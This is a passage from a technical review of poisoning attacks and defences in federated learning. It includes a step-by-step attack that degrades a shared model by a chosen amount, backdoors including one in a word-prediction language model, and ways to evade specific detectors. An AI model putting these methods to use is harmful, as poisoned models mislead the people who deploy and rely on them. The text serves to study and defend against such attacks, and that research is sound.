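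An attack's measured lifespan, or how long its effect lasts after the attack stops, depends on the threshold used. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of abnormal events in surveillance video with four workers. One worker, which held 38% of the training videos, relabelled abnormal low-light scenes as normal. When it attacked only in some rounds, the detector's miss rate on these scenes under FedAvg peaked at 57%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. In the 919 rounds after the attack, the miss rate was above 25% in 336 rounds on average, but above 50% in only two or three.

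The lower threshold is hard to interpret because any detector misses some events in poor light, and the text gives no miss rate for an unattacked model. Kaur and colleagues also conclude that the effects of occasional attacks last longer than those of continuous ones. This was true under FedAvg, where the miss rate took 120 rounds to settle below 25% after occasional attacks and 82 after continuous ones. Under FedProx, a variant that keeps local models closer to the shared one, the effects of continuous attacks lasted longer, at 136 rounds compared with 119 for occasional ones.

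Much of the variation probably depends on whether honest workers' data counteract the backdoor. If no honest worker has examples with the trigger, their training does little to remove it. In the Reddit model, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and each worker changed only the word parameters for words in its own posts, so honest training left those for a rare trigger largely unchanged. Neurotoxin, an attack described in the *SoK* survey by Zhang and colleagues, exploits this by changing only parameters that honest workers rarely update.

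Honest workers' updates counteract natural triggers more than artificial ones. Bagdasaryan's team found that green cars made a weaker backdoor than striped walls, and suggested that green cars were closer to the honest workers' images. Low-light scenes, the trigger in *STAIN-FL*, are even more common, which may be why the peak was so brief. But with a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter anything when the model is in use. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used features such as sunglasses and found that these backdoors remain a practical threat. They warn that testing only with artificial patches can make defences look stronger than they are.

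### A chosen amount of damage

An attacker may also want to lower accuracy by a set amount, as in Shejwalkar and colleagues' example of rival companies. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, developed an attack for this purpose. It needs only the malicious workers' data and the shared models they receive. The attacker repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the next shared model ŵ from the trend in earlier ones. It keeps a running average s of the shared models and a running average r of s, both with weight a on the newest value, and computes ŵ = ((2 − a)s − r)/(1 − a).
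2. Starting from ŵ, it trains a worse model w* until accuracy on its own held-out data falls to the chosen level. The loss also penalises distance from ŵ.
3. Each of the f malicious workers adds (n/(ηf)) · (w* − ŵ) to its honest update.

The server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n, so the f additions together move the model from ŵ to w*. With a fifth of the workers malicious and η = 1, each addition is five times as long as the distance from ŵ to w*. This attacker predicts the effect of the honest updates instead of relying on them to cancel out, as model replacement does, so the attack can in principle work earlier in training.

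The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the intended and actual drops in accuracy for an image classifier with 20% of workers malicious. DnC is a rule that discards updates that lie far out along the direction in which updates vary most.

| Rule | Intended drop 2.5 | Intended drop 5 | Intended drop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Norm bounding | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
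| Multi-Krum | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Centred clipping | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| DnC | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

The formula is exact only for the mean, but the attack also came close to the intended drop in accuracy under most of the robust rules, perhaps because a small drop requires only a small deviation. Across nine rules and three intended drops, the actual drop differed from the intended one by less than one point in 22 of 27 cases.

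The conditions favoured the attacker. Workers held similar data, so accuracy on the attacker's own examples was a good guide to overall accuracy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested a version of the attack meant to ruin the model, which became weaker when the server selected workers at random because the attacker could not act in every round. Random selection would probably also make the amount of damage harder to control.

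The attack is classed as untargeted because the attacker does not care which inputs the model gets wrong. The attacker aims for a certain level of accuracy, which many different models could have.

### Damaging the shared model while keeping a good one

Most attackers who ruin the shared model can no longer use it themselves. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes malicious workers who send harmful updates while training a better model for themselves. These workers pool the honest gradients from their own data to train a private model. They also keep one model that follows the server's updates and another that follows their own harmful updates. A small classifier then learns to combine the three models' predictions.

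In the experiments, 50 workers held similar data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of them used the small-deviations attack by Baruch and colleagues.

| Rule | Shared model, no attack | Shared model, attacked | Attackers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61.3% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.3% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Median | 55.3% | 31.6% | 51.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.2% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
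| Bulyan | 59.4% | 16.2% | 51.6% |

The attackers' model was much better than the attacked shared model, but always worse than the one they could have had by taking part honestly. The attack therefore makes sense only for a worker who values being ahead of the others more than having the best possible model. The lead also depends on the share of workers that are malicious, and was only 1.5 to 4.3 points when that share was 20%.

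The accuracy of the attackers' model hardly changed with the state of the shared model. Much of that accuracy may therefore come from 20 workers training together on 40% of the data, and less from what they extract from the server. The method also worked with flipped labels. With Bulyan as the aggregation rule, when the malicious workers changed each label to the adjacent class, the shared model reached 26.1% accuracy and their own model reached 49.4%.

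### Steering compared with preventing convergence

FedThief pursues both goals at once, but with separate models. The following table compares the two families of attack.

| | Preventing convergence or ruining the model | Steering to a chosen result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | High loss; almost any bad model will do | A chosen model, error or level of accuracy |
| Need for convergence | None | Usually high, because ordinary accuracy must be good and replacement works best when honest updates cancel |
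| Visibility in overall accuracy | Usually obvious | Almost none for a good backdoor; a few points when one class in ten is lost |
| Persistence | The model often recovers if the harmful updates stop or cancel out | From a few rounds to more than 1,000 for backdoors; short for flipped labels |
| Suitable measure | Loss of accuracy over all inputs, compared with a run without attackers | Success on the chosen inputs over time, together with ordinary accuracy; for controlled damage, distance from the intended drop |

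How visible an attack is also affects how long it lasts. A server that detects a collapse in accuracy can restore an earlier model, so even a very destructive update may set training back only a few rounds. If accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal, the server has no reason to do this, and a backdoor that would fade after 200 rounds can still be active when the model is deployed after 100.

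## Experiments in detecting Byzantine workers

A server that relies on a drop in accuracy to detect attacks will miss most backdoors. It can instead inspect each update on arrival and exclude workers that look Byzantine. Unlike taking the median, this requires the server to distinguish Byzantine workers from honest ones with unusual data.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of honest workers that the server wrongly flags, and the false negative rate as the share of malicious workers that it misses. The effect of these errors depends on how many workers are malicious. Suppose a detector catches every malicious worker but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 workers, it excludes 35 honest workers if 300 are malicious, and about 50 if only one is.

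The table shows what four signals reveal when honest workers hold similar data. The reasons follow below.

| Behaviour | Size of the update | Angle to honest updates | Output-layer gradients | Loss on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Weak | Weak in a large network | Strong for the affected classes | Strong if many labels are wrong |
| Gradient ascent | None for one step, strong for many | Strong | Reversed in every class | Strong |
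| Random noise | Strong unless the noise is tiny | Strong, close to a right angle | No pattern | Strong unless the noise is tiny |
| Backdoor | Strong only with scaling | Weak | Possible trace in the target class | Strong only with scaling |

### Size and angle

Checking the length of each worker's update can detect any attack that depends on a long vector, such as model replacement or many steps of gradient ascent. It can also detect most noise, because small errors in many parameters add up. In a network with 11 million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each has a length of about 33. But a worker that reverses a single gradient sends a vector exactly as long as the honest one. Benjamin and colleagues found that small deviations and the attack by Fang and colleagues can also produce updates about as long as honest ones.

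The usual measure of angle is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A reversed gradient has a cosine of −1 with the honest one. The cosine between random noise in 11 million dimensions and any fixed direction is typically within about 0.0003 of zero.

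A malicious update can have a high cosine similarity with an honest one, because a few large coordinates dominate the cosine. Suppose an honest update has one coordinate of 10 and 99 coordinates of 0.1. An attacker who copies the large coordinate and reverses all the others gets a cosine of 0.98. Benjamin and colleagues therefore measure the share of coordinates on which two updates agree in sign, minus the share on which they disagree, which is −0.98 in this example. Workers that disagree with most of the others have little or no influence on the direction each parameter moves, so the method needs an honest majority.

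Attackers with a common goal may also send unusually similar updates, so an earlier defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of workers whose updates are alike. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) reports that FoolsGold worked well when the task was classifying film reviews. When MNIST digits were divided evenly among the workers, however, honest updates were so alike that FoolsGold penalised them, and an attack that relabelled 7s as 1s succeeded almost every time.

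### FLTrust

A server that has only the workers' updates can measure how they differ but not which of them are right. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference direction of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, 100 examples in most of their tests, and computes an update g₀ from it in every round. For a keyboard model, company employees could type the examples. Each worker's update gᵢ then gets a trust score

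sᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀)

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average, weighted by these scores:

(Σ sᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ) / Σ sᵢ

For example, let g₀ be (1, 0). An update of (−20, 0) has a cosine of −1 with g₀ and gets no weight. An honest update of (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight of 0.8. An attacker who sends (3, −4) still gets a weight of 0.6 because the update has a positive cosine with g₀, and its second coordinate cancels the honest worker's. An honest worker whose rare data produce (0, 1) gets no weight.

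Cao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which attacks each part stops. They used moderately heterogeneous MNIST data and 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The table gives test error in per cent. The optimised attack is the one Fang and colleagues designed against the trimmed mean.

| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Optimised attack | Scaled backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
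| Negative cosines kept as negative weights | 28 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| Lengths not equalised | 5 | 6 | 8 | 94 |
| Server trains alone on its 100 examples | 21 | – | – | – |

Equalising the lengths of the updates helped mainly against the scaled backdoor, which the angle check alone did not stop. With both measures, the backdoor worked on at most 3% of triggered inputs across six datasets. The server had far too few examples of its own to train a good model, so it still needed the workers.

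Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, in which the attacker knows g₀ and every honest update. Even with 60% of workers malicious, the error on evenly divided MNIST data stayed at 4%, the same as with mean aggregation and no attack.

### Output-layer gradients and LFighter

Label flipping is hard to detect from the whole update of a large network. To show this, Jebreel and colleagues had one worker train a network of about 11 million parameters twice on the same CIFAR-10 images, once with correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. They compared the two updates in full and then in parts of the output layer, which has one neuron for each class.

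| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Neurons for cats and dogs | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55 | 66 | 18° |

A server using FLTrust would have given these two updates nearly the same trust score, because their angles to any third vector differ by at most 0.4°. FLTrust did well against label flipping in the paper that introduced it, but the attackers there flipped the labels of every class, not just one.

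The attack shows up in the output layer because a false label changes the softmax gradient only for the true and false classes. Honest workers and attackers label all other classes the same way, so the gradients for those classes shrink as the model learns. For the true and false classes, their gradients keep pointing in opposite directions and stay large.

Jebreel and colleagues turned this into a defence, which they named LFighter when they published it in a journal in 2024. When every worker has several classes, the server does the following in each round:

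1. It extracts the output-layer gradients from every update.
2. For each class, it adds up the lengths of all workers' gradients for that class's neuron. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
3. It splits the workers into two clusters according to their gradients for these two neurons.
4. For each worker, it finds the largest angle to any other worker in the same cluster. It averages these angles over the cluster and multiplies the average by the cluster's share of all workers.
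5. It discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining updates in full.

Small or tightly packed clusters score lower. If seven honest workers have an average largest angle of 60° and three attackers have one of 20°, the scores are 42 and 6, and the server discards the attackers. With five of each and the same angles, the scores are 30 and 10, so the method can still work when half the workers flip labels.

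In tests on CIFAR-10 images divided evenly among 20 workers, LFighter excluded every attacker, even when half the workers relabelled dogs as cats. It also kept accuracy on the attacked class steady during training, which Jebreel and colleagues measured by dividing the standard deviation of that accuracy by its mean. With moderately uneven data and 40% attackers, this ratio was 0.15 for LFighter, 0.28 for plain averaging of the workers' updates and 0.45 for Multi-Krum. Without an attack, it was 0.14 for both LFighter and plain averaging.

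### The cost of excluding rare data

LFighter always forms two clusters and discards one, so it excludes at least one worker even when all workers are honest. If one worker's gradient is so unusual that it forms its own cluster, that cluster's largest angle is zero because there is no other worker to compare it with, and the server discards it. Excluding an honest worker does little harm when the workers have similar data, but when the data is uneven, the excluded worker may be the only one with a certain class.

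Peng and colleagues also tested LFighter at two intermediate levels of heterogeneity, again with one poisoned worker in ten. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST in per cent. The data are more uneven at β = 0.03 than at β = 0.05.

| Probability of flipping | Mean, β = 0.05 | LFighter, β = 0.05 | Mean, β = 0.03 | LFighter, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7 | 86.2 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.4 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 85.0 |
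| 0.8 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 94.0 |

LFighter did better under the full attack than with no attack. When the poisoned worker flipped every label, its gradient probably stood out more than any honest worker's, and the server discarded it. When the worker flipped few labels or none, the server seems to have discarded honest workers' gradients instead. The loss of about nine points is close to what a model would lose if it never learned one of the ten digits.

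Jebreel and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and use a different procedure when each worker has examples of only one class. The server then forms a number of clusters determined by the data, ideally one for each class. If two clusters have their largest gradient at the same output neuron, the server discards the workers in the smaller cluster as probable label flippers. It also discards workers that fit into no cluster.

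The test of this procedure used 100 workers, ten of whom had only 7s and ten only 1s. When some of the workers with 7s relabelled them as 1s, their gradients lay close to those of the honest workers with 1s, but in a separate cluster. The server excluded no honest workers. But the procedure needs at least two honest workers for each class, since a lone worker with a rare class looks like an outlier. The server also has to know which procedure to use, which it can find out, for example, by asking workers which classes they have.

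### Loss on trusted data

A server with clean data can also test each worker's model directly. In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server computes every submitted model's loss on this data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models whose losses are in the low group. The server does not need to know how many workers are malicious.

This can work even if most workers are malicious. Suppose the loss on the server's data differs from the true loss by at most ε for every model, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. On the server's data, that model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the honest workers' models. Both figures are within ε of their true values, so the chosen model's true loss is at most 2ε above the honest models' average true loss. In the experiments, the server averages a group of models, so this simple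 version of the argument does not directly apply.

Kritharakis and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with ten workers that had similar data. Five of the workers attacked from round 15 to the end. The table compares the method's accuracy with Multi-Krum's, in per cent, averaged over the rounds after the attack began.

| Attack | Loss-based, CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10 | Loss-based, MNIST | Multi-Krum, MNIST |
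|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 66.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Label flipping | 64.9 | 65.1 | 98.4 | 49.8 |
| Sign flipping | 65.5 | 65.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Random noise | 64.9 | 65.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Multi-Krum matched the loss-based method in every case except label flipping on MNIST. Five workers who all flip labels in the same way can be closer to one another than honest workers are, and loss on correctly labelled data shows which group is right, while distances do not. Noise was easy to detect because it had a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter.

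In these tests, the server judged models on part of the standard test set, about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for MNIST. That is roughly as many as each worker had for training, whereas FLTrust used 100. Kritharakis and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the server excluded honest workers, and they left heterogeneous data for future work. An honest worker with only pictures of kangaroos would probably return a model that labels every image a kangaroo, which would have a high loss on a balanced test set.

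An unscaled backdoor should pass this test, because it keeps the loss on ordinary inputs low. The server could detect it only if the trusted data included the trigger, which is more likely for natural triggers such as poor light than for artificial ones.

### Workers that change their behaviour

A server that sees the same workers repeatedly can look for changes in their models. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023), the server compares each worker's model with the previous shared model and with models it accepted earlier from the same worker. It treats low similarity as a warning and removes models that lie more than three standard deviations from the norm. This can expose a worker that turns malicious partway through training, but a worker that has flipped its labels since the first round shows no such change.

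*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) presents FLANDERS, a method that treats updates as a time series. Over 50 rounds with 20% of workers malicious, the server flagged every malicious worker and no honest one under every attack except one, labelled OPT. An older detector, FLDetector, did worse overall. It assumes that the same workers are malicious in every round, and it cannot recognise the first bad update from a previously honest worker.

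If a defence relies on workers' past behaviour, attackers can earn trust by behaving honestly in some rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against workers that decide in each round whether to attack. It evaluates each round separately, so an attacker gains no advantage from earlier honest behaviour. The server needs at least two workers that it knows to be honest, rather than clean data.

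The server first reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then chooses a radius, preferably a small one, from the distances between the known honest workers' updates, and groups updates that have enough neighbours within this radius. It keeps the group around the known honest workers' updates, or the group nearest to them, and drops any update in that group that is too far from all the known honest ones.

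Honest workers with unusual data may not belong to any group at this stage. To recover them, a small neural network places artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server groups everything again. Any real update that the artificial points connect to the honest group now counts as honest. The server discards the artificial points and the remaining outliers, then averages the original updates.

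Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, of which up to 10% or up to 60% attacked in any round. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Min-Max and Min-Sum are attacks that keep false updates close to honest ones. FLGuardian, another defence based on clustering, examines the network layer by layer.

| Rule | No attack | Small deviations, 10% | Small deviations, 60% | Min-Max, 10% | Min-Max, 60% |
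|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 | 43.3 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 | 53.4 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 16.6 | 80.1 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

FLGuardian failed when attackers were in the majority, as expected of a method that trusts the larger group. EnCAgg can survive a malicious majority because the server can use the known honest workers to choose between the groups. This advantage was considerable here, since with 60% of the 20 workers malicious, two to four of the remaining eight were known to be honest.

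FLTrust performed poorly here but well in its own tests, which did not include these two attacks. An update with small deviations can still point in roughly the same direction as g₀ and so keep much of its trust score. The size of this effect is uncertain, because FLTrust lost far less to small deviations in the tests by Mouri and colleagues, even though the share of attackers was twice as large.

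An attacker who knows EnCAgg can try to hide its changes in the directions that the server ignores when it reduces each update to two numbers. Zhang and colleagues simulated this attack. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious workers and 94.7% with 60%, compared with 95.5% and 73.1% for the mean. The attack probably remained weak because when many attackers push their updates far in the same direction, the updates vary more in that direction, so the server would include it in its comparison.

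When no workers attacked, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.5 points lower with EnCAgg than with the mean. Most of the protection for unusual honest workers seems to come from the first grouping, because removing the artificial points lowered performance on a news recommendation task by only about 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test label flipping or gradient ascent. They report the final model's quality but not false positive or false negative rates.

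### Secure aggregation

All these detectors need access to individual updates, which Cao and colleagues state as an assumption. Secure aggregation hides these updates because they can reveal private information about the data used to compute them.

To hide their updates, each pair of workers can agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. After adding and subtracting their shared numbers, they might send 15.8, −32 and 19.1. The total is still 2.9, so the server can compute the mean, but it can't infer any worker's update from the separate values. If one worker's true update were −20, its masked value would look just as random as the others.

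The server can still cancel a round that made the shared model worse, but it cannot identify which worker was responsible, and cancelling the round also discards the honest workers' updates.

Cryptography partly solves this problem. Each worker encrypts its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm is at most τ. The server rejects any update without a valid proof and decrypts only the sum of the rest. This enforces the same limit as norm bounding without revealing individual updates.

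Harmful updates of ordinary length would still pass. To detect them, the server would need proofs about direction or the output layer, which require more computation. For instance, if the server published g₀ first, a worker could prove that its update has a positive inner product with g₀, as FLTrust requires. Publishing g₀ would also show attackers which direction to imitate, but the strongest attacker that Cao and colleagues tested already knew that direction.

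## Tests under the conditions of deployed systems

Most simulated attacks on robust aggregation rules involve between a sixth and a half of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that nobody could control that share of the phones in a large system, and that attacks by a realistic number of phones do little harm even if the server takes the plain mean. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which trains its keyboard model with federated learning.

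### The cost of controlling workers

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of workers for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and from discussions among experts at a 2020 Google workshop, not from a count of compromised devices. The limit for model poisoning is lower because taking over a phone's software is harder than changing its data.

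Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attack that needs 25% of workers would require 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock their operating systems, rent a network of hijacked phones, or compromise a popular app. Buying enough phones to control 0.01% of installations would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion.

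The attacker would then have to evade antimalware checks, and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, which robust aggregation assumes is honest.

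The cost of reaching a given percentage depends on the size of the system. For a service with 100,000 phones, 0.01% is ten phones, which cost $250. The engineering costs remain, but the purchase price would no longer stop anyone. The cost argument also does not cover faults, such as a bad app update, which could reverse a sign on millions of phones at once.

Mouri and colleagues think an attacker could reach a significant number of workers through malware, a flaw in a widely used app or a compromised software update. They point to real malware campaigns as precedents but do not estimate what share of workers such a campaign would reach. They consider fake workers less realistic because they must pass the server's identity checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep fake workers out, although they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake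 accounts that year.

### The production study

Companies do not release the data behind their federated models, so Shejwalkar and colleagues imitated a deployed system with public datasets. They used FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of 197,324 shopping records in 100 classes. FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so they split each writer's characters into ten parts to get 34,000 workers.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
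|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Selected per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Number of workers at 0.1% | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Number of workers at 0.01% | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

It is unclear how they simulated a tenth of a worker.

The attackers either flipped labels or used projected gradient ascent, which increases the loss and then scales the update to suit the server's aggregation rule. When that rule was the mean, they made the update enormous. The next table shows the accuracy with the mean, in per cent, from the paper's introduction.

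| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, 0.1% of workers | Gradient ascent, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the mean is "highly robust" in practice. The label flipping results support this, especially since the poisoned workers had far more data than a phone could process. On FEMNIST, 34 poisoned workers with 20,000 examples each would hold slightly more data than all the honest workers combined. On CIFAR-10, the one poisoned worker had 50,000 examples, as many as the whole honest training set.

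The results for gradient ascent are less reassuring. It reduced accuracy by 9 to 10 points on two of the three datasets, a larger drop than the fall from 85% to 78–82% that Shejwalkar and colleagues give as an example of a commercially damaging attack.

The accepted symposium manuscript by Shejwalkar and colleagues gives two conflicting sets of figures for FEMNIST and does not reconcile them. In the introduction, label flipping lowers accuracy by 2 points and gradient ascent by 10. In the results section, accuracy starts at 82.3% and falls by about 5 points under label flipping and 2 points under gradient ascent. Because the more damaging attack differs between the two sets, the study does not establish which is worse for FEMNIST.

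### What random selection does for the mean

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of the mean to random selection. If 0.01% of workers are compromised and the server selects 50 per round, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised worker is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Nearly all rounds are therefore clean. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the server makes 50,000 selections, and the chance that at least one of them is a compromised worker is

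1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Under the mean, one enormous update is enough to stop the model learning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves observe.

The reported accuracy can still be high because it is the best accuracy a run reaches in any round. A model that reaches 82% in round 300 and collapses in round 301 scores 82%. If each round has a 0.5% chance of including a compromised worker, half of all runs would include one by round 139, and about 8% would include none in 500 rounds. The score then depends heavily on when a compromised worker first happens to be included, which may be why the two sets of figures for FEMNIST differ so much.

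Scoring the best round makes sense if the operator tests the model after every round and can return to an earlier version. If the model collapses, the operator then loses only one round of training. The table shows the average number of rounds out of 1,000 that would include a compromised worker.

| Workers selected per round | 0.01% compromised | 0.1% compromised | 1% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
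| 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 222 |
| 50 | 5 | 49 | 395 |
| 500 | 49 | 394 | 993 |
| 5,000 | 393 | 993 | 1,000 |

With 50 workers per round and 0.01% compromised, the operator would have to repeat about five rounds in 1,000. With 5,000 workers per round, which Shejwalkar and colleagues give as the upper end for deployed systems, it would have to repeat more than a third. If 0.1% were compromised, almost no round of that size would be usable. In their tests with 1% compromised, selecting more workers per round also made gradient ascent more harmful under the mean, but made no noticeable difference to the other attacks.

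Shejwalkar and colleagues show that training can produce a good model before the first round in which an attacker takes part. FedAvg helps because it needs fewer rounds than FedSGD, so the server has fewer chances to select an attacker. They present these results as contradicting earlier claims that one compromised worker can prevent convergence when the server averages updates. But the proof by Blanchard and colleagues concerns rounds in which the attacker takes part, and it still holds in those rounds.

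### Random selection with a robust rule

A robust rule can tolerate compromised workers only up to a limit in each round, and a small sample may exceed that limit by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) begins with a server that selects one worker per round. Training can succeed only if the selected worker is honest in all T rounds. If a fraction δ of workers is compromised, the probability of this is (1 − δ)ᵀ. Over 1,000 rounds, this is 90% for δ = 0.01% but only 37% for δ = 0.1%.

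For larger samples, they give a condition that keeps the number of Byzantine workers at or below a limit b in every round, with probability at least p. If the server selects s workers and b/s lies between δ and one half, it is enough that

s ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b/s, δ)

where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). D grows as the tolerated share b/s rises further above the expected share δ, so a server that tolerates more Byzantine workers can use a smaller sample.

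Suppose the operator wants to be 99% sure that, over 1,000 rounds, the server never selects more Byzantine workers than its rule tolerates. If the fraction of Byzantine workers, δ, is 0.1%, a server that selects 50 workers per round and tolerates five Byzantine ones easily meets this condition. If δ is 30%, the server has to select about 140 workers and tolerate nearly half of them being Byzantine. Random selection therefore endangers robust rules mainly at the high values of δ common in simulations.

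Allouah and colleagues also prove that selecting more workers beyond a certain number hardly reduces the error that Byzantine workers cause. More local steps can reduce this error if the step sizes are small enough, because an honest update then averages out more of the gradient noise.

### The case for norm bounding

At the fractions of compromised workers that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 1% of workers compromised, the loss was still below one point in most settings. In the 5,000-round test, norm bounding lost a little accuracy, but Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected.

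Even a simple rule was enough because so few workers were compromised. If the server limits every update to length τ, compromised workers who make up a share δ of a round can move the mean by at most δτ. One compromised worker among 50 can move it by at most 0.02τ, and if 0.01% of all workers are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes one. With 5,000 workers per round and 0.1% compromised, nearly every round includes an attacker, but the average shift is at most 0.001τ. Tests with such small attacks can hardly distinguish between robust rules.

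The differences in computation are much larger. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so for 5,000 updates the server has to compute about 12.5 million distances, each over all the model's parameters. For norm bounding, it computes only 5,000 lengths, one per update. Shejwalkar and colleagues found no gain in accuracy to justify the extra computation, even when they raised the share of compromised workers to 10%. At that share, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did, although the trimmed mean had the stronger theoretical guarantee.

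Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping the size of each worker's dataset as a separate defence against label flipping. A minimum size may also help, because honest workers with more data send better updates. A phone with poisoned data still runs the server's program, so these limits would apply to it, but an attacker who controls the phone's software can ignore them.

These tests cover only untargeted attacks. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, some backdoors survived a limit on the length of updates when 5% of workers were malicious. An operator that adopts norm bounding because of the production study could therefore still be vulnerable to backdoors.

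Shejwalkar's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), combines the production study with earlier work on much larger attacks. When 20% of workers were malicious, carefully designed attacks could defeat defences that had strong guarantees. Shejwalkar concludes that many of these attackers, and the defences built to stop them, are of theoretical interest but little practical use. This conclusion depends mainly on the estimate of how many workers an attacker can control.

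### Banks and hospitals

Random selection does not protect a group of organisations that all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that such a group is hard to break into. Its members are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software, and a model poisoner would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training. The researchers argue that large data breaches are not a good precedent because they are brief and steal information without changing the infrastructure. They did not test model poisoning in this setting.

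In some tests, a portion of the organisations' customers or patients supplied false data. The 50 organisations trained on everything their users provided, and each compromised user supplied 100 times the average amount. The compromised users were either spread evenly over the organisations or concentrated in a few. The effect on accuracy was negligible even with mean aggregation, because honest users or honest organisations greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

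Peng and colleagues found more damage than Shejwalkar and colleagues did when they poisoned one worker in ten. With very uneven data, accuracy fell by 9.5 points when the server averaged the workers' updates. Each hospital in a group of ten has five times the weight it would have in a group of 50, and it may be the only source of some class. Shejwalkar and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-10 and Purchase data more evenly, so an honest worker was less likely to be the only one with a class.

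Peng and colleagues object that the production study poisons only tiny fractions of workers, below 0.1%, and offers no theory. The objection about fractions overlooks the study's tests with up to 10% of workers poisoned, although Shejwalkar and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the small fractions. The objection about theory is fair, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves list guarantees for systems that select a small share of workers as an open problem. Allouah and colleagues have since provided such a guarantee for robust rules, but it does not apply to the mean.

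Contracts and criminal penalties deter attackers but do not prevent mistakes. If one of ten hospitals mistakenly installs a program that reverses its updates, δ is 0.1 in every round until someone notices. The study's case for trusting organisations does not cover such mistakes.

### Random participation and uneven devices

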